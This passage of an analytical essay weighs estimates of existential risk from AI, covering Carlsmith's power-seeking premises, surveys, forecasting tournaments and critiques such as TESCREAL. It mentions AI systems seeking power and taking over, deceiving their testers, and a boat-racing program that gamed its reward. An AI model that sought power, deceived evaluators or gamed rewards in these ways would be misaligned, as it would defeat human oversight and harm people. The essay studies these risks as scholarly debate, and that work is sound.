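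He thought a hostile AI might well keep people alive, perhaps because they would be the most interesting thing it could study, but that they would then live under its control. His estimate therefore relies on the broad concept of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where people survive, and it would be inaccurate to quote it as a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone.

What Ord meant by "unaligned" is less clear. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* listed five things the word might cover. An AI system might pursue aims of its own, or try to follow instructions and make a catastrophic mistake. It might obey a malicious owner, or give people what they think they want instead of what is truly valuable. A system with no aims at all could still do harm, for example by destabilizing nuclear deterrence. Ord concentrated on systems that seize control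 for their own ends and mentioned misuse and a gradual handover of power as "other threats". If his figure leaves those threats out, his estimate of the total risk from AI should be higher than one in ten.

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved very far and that the picture for AI was mixed. In 2020, he said, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values. Language models had since replaced them, and their training data included an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong, so the challenge was now to make them act on it. Language models were also not inherently agents, although Ord expected that people could turn them into agents, as developers have since done. He was encouraged by governments' new interest in AI risk, but worried that the race between the largest technology companies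 would push them to take more risks.

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, almost the opposite of what Bostrom had recommended in 2002. His median estimate for when AI would be able to take over the world was 2038.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's two factors leave out most of the steps between building a very capable system and losing control of the future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* supplies them. Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He published these probabilities in 2021, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true:

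| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
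| 5. This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise is about the technical problem. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, and do not directly choose the aims it acquires. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, because this scored more. Carlsmith still gave the premise a probability of only 40 percent. He thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would reveal many problems unless a system deliberately deceived its testers.

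He was also unsure that an AI system that did great damage would go on to take over. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the disempowerment of humanity. Serious accidents might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. But governments had still not solved climate change more than 30 years after a scientific consensus about it began to form in the 1980s. Companies might also deploy systems they knew were unsafe, for fear of falling behind less cautious rivals.

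Only the sixth premise uses the concept of existential catastrophe, and it lowers the estimate only from 5.4 to 5.1 percent. The first five are predictions about technology, companies and governments, so someone could accept them all without any view about the value of the far future. A person who expected AI systems to create a good world without us could reject the sixth premise and accept the rest. Carlsmith doubted that greater intelligence would lead a system to adopt better goals, just as a program designed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He accepted that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but wanted humanity to choose this deliberately. He did not ask whether reducing the risk should come before other work.

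In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Progress since then has made the first two premises much more likely. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, and in 2026 an AI system disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If we set both premises to 1 and leave the others unchanged, the result is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 percent. This is only an illustration, because the same progress should also affect the other four figures. Experience with real systems may make alignment look easier or harder than it did in 2021, and an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.

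Small changes like these compound across six factors. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Some critics think the method biases the answer downward. People rarely give a single premise a probability close to 100 percent, so adding premises tends to shrink the product. Ten premises at 90 percent each come to only 35 percent. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would probably be much more pessimistic about alignment and governments than we are now.

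Carlsmith replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many steps. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was weak evidence because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound. He suggested adding a percentage point or two to account for this.

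A deeper disagreement is about whether catastrophe or survival needs explaining. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the risk above 77 percent, thought that many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland similarly complained that Carlsmith had asked how a catastrophe might come about, when he could have asked how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Avoiding disaster until 2070 is not enough if the danger continues afterwards. Carlsmith, by contrast, doubted his own argument because it described "a very specific way things could go", and he felt that such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

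Separating the premises lets people say which ones they doubt. The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to review the argument. Carlsmith published their individual probabilities in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

### Surveys, tournaments and language models

In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time frame specified. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Answers varied widely, with the middle 90 percent ranging from 0 to 70 percent.

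In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave 12 percent. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a newer panel by the institute that uses the same threshold. Deaths on that scale would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, and the question excludes takeovers in which few people die, so the answers are not directly comparable with Ord's or Carlsmith's estimates.

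By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their records therefore give no clear reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk.

Superforecasters have done badly on AI specifically. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were also too cautious, but did better. Superforecasters may be underestimating the danger too, but this doesn't necessarily follow from underestimating progress.

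This does not follow, because faster progress mainly affects Carlsmith's first two premises. Someone who had accepted his figures for them and now treats both as certain would roughly double their estimate of the risk. Someone who had thought such systems very unlikely this century would have to raise it more, but could still believe that developers will learn to control them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* supports this. When the institute brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux of their disagreement. The questions that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the worried group cared more about alignment research. Todd's result is still a good reason not to defer to superforecasters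 about AI just because they have done well on other subjects.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' survey question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. In 88 percent of answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

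Kauk warned against treating this apparent consensus as a set of independent judgments. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included published estimates of this risk, and about 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The study is better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of how large it is. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7 percent for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Better judgment or differences in training could explain the increase.

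### Why the numbers are hard to test

We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days with a 10 percent forecast of rain. We can't check estimates of existential catastrophe this way, because none has happened and nobody would be left to check after an extinction. Reaching 2070 safely would be consistent with Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent, but also with an estimate of 40 percent. Evidence from smaller harms doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

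*Homo sapiens* has survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 percent per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Ord concluded that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. This record provides no evidence about the risk from AI. Even industrial technology as a whole has existed for only about two centuries, which Ord said was too short to rule out a risk as high as 50 percent per century.

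The record of survival has another weakness, known as an observation selection effect. If a thousand inhabited planets each had a 90 percent chance of a disaster that ended all life, about a hundred would escape, and everyone living on them would look back on an unbroken record of survival. They would be wrong to conclude that their planets had been safe. Bostrom warned in 2002 that our own past might mislead us in the same way. He added that if natural disasters were frequent, we might expect to find ourselves earlier in human history, but nobody had a settled theory of which observers to include in the comparison.

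The "Doomsday argument" is an attempt to forecast humanity's future with this kind of reasoning. If we think of ourselves as a random sample of all the people who will ever live, we are unlikely to be among the very first, so there may not be a vast number still to come. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that some of its conditions do not hold in our case.

Selection effects also limit what we can learn from having avoided an AI catastrophe so far. However great the danger of extinction has been, anyone discussing it must live in a world where humanity survived. The effect is weaker for a takeover that leaves people alive, since they could see that it had happened.

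The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these forecasts. They note that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much time worrying about an alien invasion. But AI differs from an alien invasion because companies are openly trying to build very powerful systems. A government that ignores the risk is also relying on an estimate, which is that the probability is close to zero. The existing forecasts are not precise enough to distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 10 percent risk, so they are a poor basis for an exact budget, but they do show that many people who have studied the question do not consider the risk negligible.

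### From extinction to "AI risks"

In May 2023 hundreds of experts, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement refers only to extinction, it doesn't depend on any view of humanity's potential. But it also leaves out the possibility that people survive permanently controlled by AI, which Ord and Carlsmith both include in their estimates.

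Some politicians soon adopted the broader term. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to humanity". A committee of the British Parliament listed an "existential challenge" among twelve issues for policymakers, though it described this as a major threat to human life. The British government then held an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Ord said in his 2024 talk that the summit explicitly focused on existential risk.

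The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed there was more cautious. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control, but did not use the words "existential" or "extinction". "Catastrophic" can mean much less than either, as it does in the 2025 Californian law. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could cover extinction and a permanent loss of control, or only more familiar harms.

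## Objections from Torres, Gebru, Cremer and Kemp

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a long critique of their own field. They agreed that humanity might go extinct and that people should study how. But they objected that a small group had built its own idea of a good future into the concept of existential risk, when governments and the United Nations were beginning to use the concept.

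In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a revised version of that critique, Cremer and Kemp call their target the techno-utopian approach. It combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to become something more than human. Together these imply that the best future is an enormous posthuman civilization, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to reach it. Few authors accept all of this. Cremer and Kemp offer it as an "ideal type", much as people speak of capitalism although no two capitalist countries are alike. The description fits Bostrom's early papers closely but Ord less well, since several of his reasons for preventing catastrophe have nothing to do with utilitarianism.

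### Whose idea of a good future?

If people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but without major technological progress, that is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definitions, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this hard to accept.

Existential catastrophes need not all be equally bad, but a total utilitarian who hopes to settle the universe would consider a quiet billion years on Earth almost as bad as extinction. Those years might hold 10^16 lives, while one of Bostrom's estimates for a future of simulated minds spread across space is 10^58. For someone who thought the billion years worth 60 percent of the best possible future, the loss would be only 40 percent of the loss from extinction, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe at either of the thresholds Greaves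 suggested. Whether the same future counts as an existential catastrophe thus depends on the ethics that people bring to the definition. Cremer and Kemp therefore think that neutral words such as "potential" and "expected value" hide the value judgment, and they credit Bostrom with at least making his own explicit.

Ord proposed postponing the question of what humanity's potential is until existential risk is very low, and then discussing it patiently in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell whether the risk is low without already knowing what would count as losing that potential. For example, *The Precipice* treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and they find no explanation of why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should agree. A commenter on Cremer's online post about the paper, *Democratising Risk*, gave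 the reason that nearly half of all children might die in a world without industry.

The evidence that these values are unusual is thin. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. That survey covered only one association, so it can't show how many other people would welcome a much longer and healthier life. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows what the wider public thinks, and that an unpopular view could still be correct. They object to relying on a single view while the ethical questions are unsettled.

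The usual reply is that many other moral views lead to similar priorities. Someone with no interest in posthumans might hope that eight billion ordinary people will keep living on Earth for another 100,000 years, and might care about each future life only 1 percent as much as a present one. If each person lives for a century, that future contains eight trillion people. With that discount, they count for as much as 80 billion people alive today, ten times the present population. This person has a strong reason to prevent extinction, although Thorstad's point about the risks of later centuries applies too.

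Cremer and Kemp partly accept this reply. They think there is a strong case that different theories of value should be concerned about extinction, but no compelling case that many of them support longtermist concern for the deep future. The reply also works for a cruel and permanent tyranny, which almost any moral view condemns, but not for technological arrest, which few people outside the techno-utopian approach would list alongside extinction and tyranny.

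They propose that scientists study what could cause global catastrophes or human extinction, while philosophers separately debate whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are worth having. This would prevent some confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, though it includes outcomes that people survive. But the division could leave out some AI risks. If AI systems permanently took power and kept everyone fed and healthy, there would be no extinction or death toll, so the scientists might have nothing to study. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that are bad under most theories of value. A permanent loss of control might well be one of them, but somebody would still have to argue for including it.

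### One hazard at a time

The best-known books on existential risk cover hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and AI one by one and assess whether each could end humanity. Cremer and Kemp consider this method decades out of date. Disaster researchers also examine how exposed people are to a hazard, how vulnerable their societies are, and how they respond. Two events can be more dangerous together than either looks alone. For example, countries might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The spraying might never kill anyone directly, but if a nuclear war stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been masking would arrive very quickly.

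Cremer and Kemp think the list also favours AI over climate change for a bad reason. Plausible claims about the climate have to fit the data, whereas an author can make a story about an unbuilt technology as complete and deadly as they like, and nobody can rule it out. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories, but a lack of data is not evidence of safety. The complaint is also dated. In 2021 the danger came from systems that nobody had built, but researchers can now run experiments on AI agents, though not on superintelligent ones. Some later work on AI is closer to what Cremer and Kemp asked for, such as Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which harms make a society less able to withstand later ones.

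### When the remedy does the harm

Climate scientists count the harm that climate policies might do as a risk in its own right. Cremer and Kemp apply this idea, called response risk, to the study of existential risk. A government can justify almost any emergency power if the threat is extinction. Their main precedent is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and it brought military secrecy that weakened democratic control. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run governments might be prone to both.

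Bostrom's work provides two examples. In 2002 he imagined that a laboratory had built the first machine able to assemble objects atom by atom, that others would soon copy it, and that a robot able to destroy the biosphere would be much easier to make than a defence against it. He hoped most countries would agree to regulate the technology. If one refused and every attempt at persuasion failed, he thought other countries should use force against it, even if it had not attacked anyone. He limited this to extreme cases in which doing nothing would probably lead to existential catastrophe. He thought the force should be no greater than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame.

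The second example is a system of universal surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the police would have to stop practically all of about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" that might do this. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones, software would watch the recordings, and officers would investigate whatever looked suspicious. He calculated that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

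Cremer and Kemp call this Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is unfair. Bostrom left open whether the urn contains a black ball. He held that the possibility gives us one reason for surveillance and stronger global government, but declined to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He warned that such a system could make tyranny more likely, and suggested starting with narrower measures such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories. But he also argued that the system might have to exist before anyone sees the danger, because there could be only days or hours in which to act. That is an argument for building the system now, even though the emergency is hypothetical, and a government that wanted the system could repeat the argument without Bostrom's caveats.

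None of this depends on astronomical numbers of future people. Bostrom counted a technology as devastating if it killed 15 percent of the world's population or cut world output by more than half for over a decade, and both fall well short of an existential catastrophe. So giving up longtermism would not remove response risk, though a belief that trillions of lives are at stake could make people willing to go further in response.

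Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to consider a simpler remedy: stopping development of the most dangerous technologies. As evidence that countries can show restraint, they cite a 1976 treaty banning weather modification in war, a tactic the United States had used in Vietnam. They argue that the techno-utopian approach rules this remedy out, because on that view never reaching technological maturity would itself be a catastrophe. Their argument applies only to a permanent halt, not to a long pause. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed, and Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence. A moratorium also carries a response risk, since someone would have to inspect computing centres and decide what to do about a country that refused.

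Cremer and Kemp see democracy as the main safeguard. They would put policies for reducing existential risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens and bring people with more varied backgrounds into the research. They argue that voters are very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. This seems a sensible check on experts who propose to risk other people's lives, but it does less for future generations, who cannot vote, as a commenter on Cremer's post pointed out. Cremer and Kemp also expect diverse groups to make more accurate judgments, citing theoretical work and experiments with citizens' assemblies. It is unclear whether this would extend to a question as unfamiliar as the probability of an AI takeover.

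The field may also have needed outside scrutiny because some people in it feared offending funders. In her post, Cremer reported that some colleagues had tried to prevent publication, largely because of this fear, though she didn't know whether it was justified. Several funders, one of them from Open Philanthropy, replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. Cremer also wrote that she and Kemp agreed with some parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism.

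### Torres on the living and the unborn

The philosopher Émile Torres was once a longtermist and now considers the view dangerous. Like Cremer and Kemp, Torres objects to treating a failure to become posthuman as comparable to extinction. Torres adds that if we measure every disaster against a future of trillions of people, the suffering of those alive today can look negligible. Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how this can happen. He listed both world wars, AIDS and the Chernobyl accident among past disasters, and called such events tragic for the people affected, but wrote that even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

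In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes between going extinct, which would probably involve billions of frightening and painful deaths, and being extinct, the state afterwards in which nobody exists to miss anything. Torres sees nothing bad in being extinct itself, so everything bad about extinction lies in how it happens. This view is close to Narveson's neutrality about creating people, but it still implies that killing everyone alive would be a very great evil. Torres rejects longtermism and also wants to stop AI development, and this view makes those two positions compatible.

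Torres thinks longtermists have no clear limit on what they may do to people now. If the goal is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table"? Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists acting on their most alarming thought experiments. Open Philanthropy, for example, divided its money between present and future people. Most people who worry about AI expect it within decades and think the danger is substantial, so their case is not a Pascal's mugging.

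Brennan also argues that the same charge applies to Torres. Torres has proposed slowing or halting technological innovation, which would harm many living people, including those who need medicines that are not yet cheap or effective. Torres has criticized Yudkowsky for supporting a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan doubts that the moratorium Torres wants could be enforced without a similar threat.

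Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. This goes too far, because philosophy matters a great deal if the risk is one in a million, or if reducing it means harming people now. Brennan admits that longtermists who refuse to follow their reasoning to its end, which they call "getting off the crazy train", struggle to name a principle for stopping. Torres has shown that the reasoning has no built-in limit, but the case that it has already led longtermists to sacrifice living people is much weaker.

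### TESCREAL

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), coined an acronym for a wider target. TESCREAL stands for seven movements:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should extend human abilities and lifespans |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create new kinds of posthuman mind |
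| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon |
| Cosmism | In its modern form, much the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better; Yudkowsky founded the community |
| Effective altruism | We should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter greatly |

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, and traced the ambition to eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their history of eugenics as two waves. In the first, Francis Galton and his followers tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to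 improve people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves because the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also find old attitudes in today's movements, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and intelligence.

An idea's origin does not refute it. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which scientists still use. Evidence of prejudice among people who build AI today is more relevant because it bears on whose interests their systems will serve, though not on whether an AI system could escape human control.

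The seven movements also disagree with one another, even about whether to build AGI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Gebru and Torres count both as TESCREAL. Torres has replied that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* repeats these words. Brennan partly agrees. A medieval peasant would easily see assumptions that Republicans and Democrats share, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world and want intelligence to spread to the stars. Yet many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The label can draw attention to shared assumptions, but it can't be used to predict whether someone will want to build AGI or ban it. Ideology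 also isn't needed to explain the race to build AGI, since the strong incentive to build very capable systems, which is Carlsmith's second premise, would explain much of it.

Gebru and Torres have another argument that doesn't depend on this history. As Jaiswal explains, they hold that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, so building one is inherently unsafe. Engineers can test a program for reading X-rays, by contrast, because its task is clear. Developers can reply that they test for particular dangers, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. But passing those tests doesn't guarantee that a model is safe in other respects, and, as Carlsmith worries, a system might deceive its testers. Gebru and Torres recommend well-defined systems for specific purposes, and some campaigners who oppose superintelligence because they fear extinction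 want much the same.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and Torres also argue that AI companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harm they already cause. Critics more often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harm, whatever the speaker's motives. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

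Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

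This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out another in people's minds. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from following the news for several years, and newspaper editors and ministers have to choose what to put first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

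*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate and found little support for the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from immediate harms. Attention to immediate harms had not fallen as discussion of existential risk increased, and in some cases it had grown. This is evidence against the claim, but attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

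It is harder to fund work on several problems than to be concerned about all of them. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given about $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. They also report that the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI safety, began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. This funding distracted from problems such as biased algorithms only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to them. Donors might instead have spent it on malaria nets or kept it. It is also hard to know whether laws on catastrophic risk displace other AI laws. Without California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, legislators might have used the time to pass a law on discrimination by AI, or they might have passed no AI law at all.
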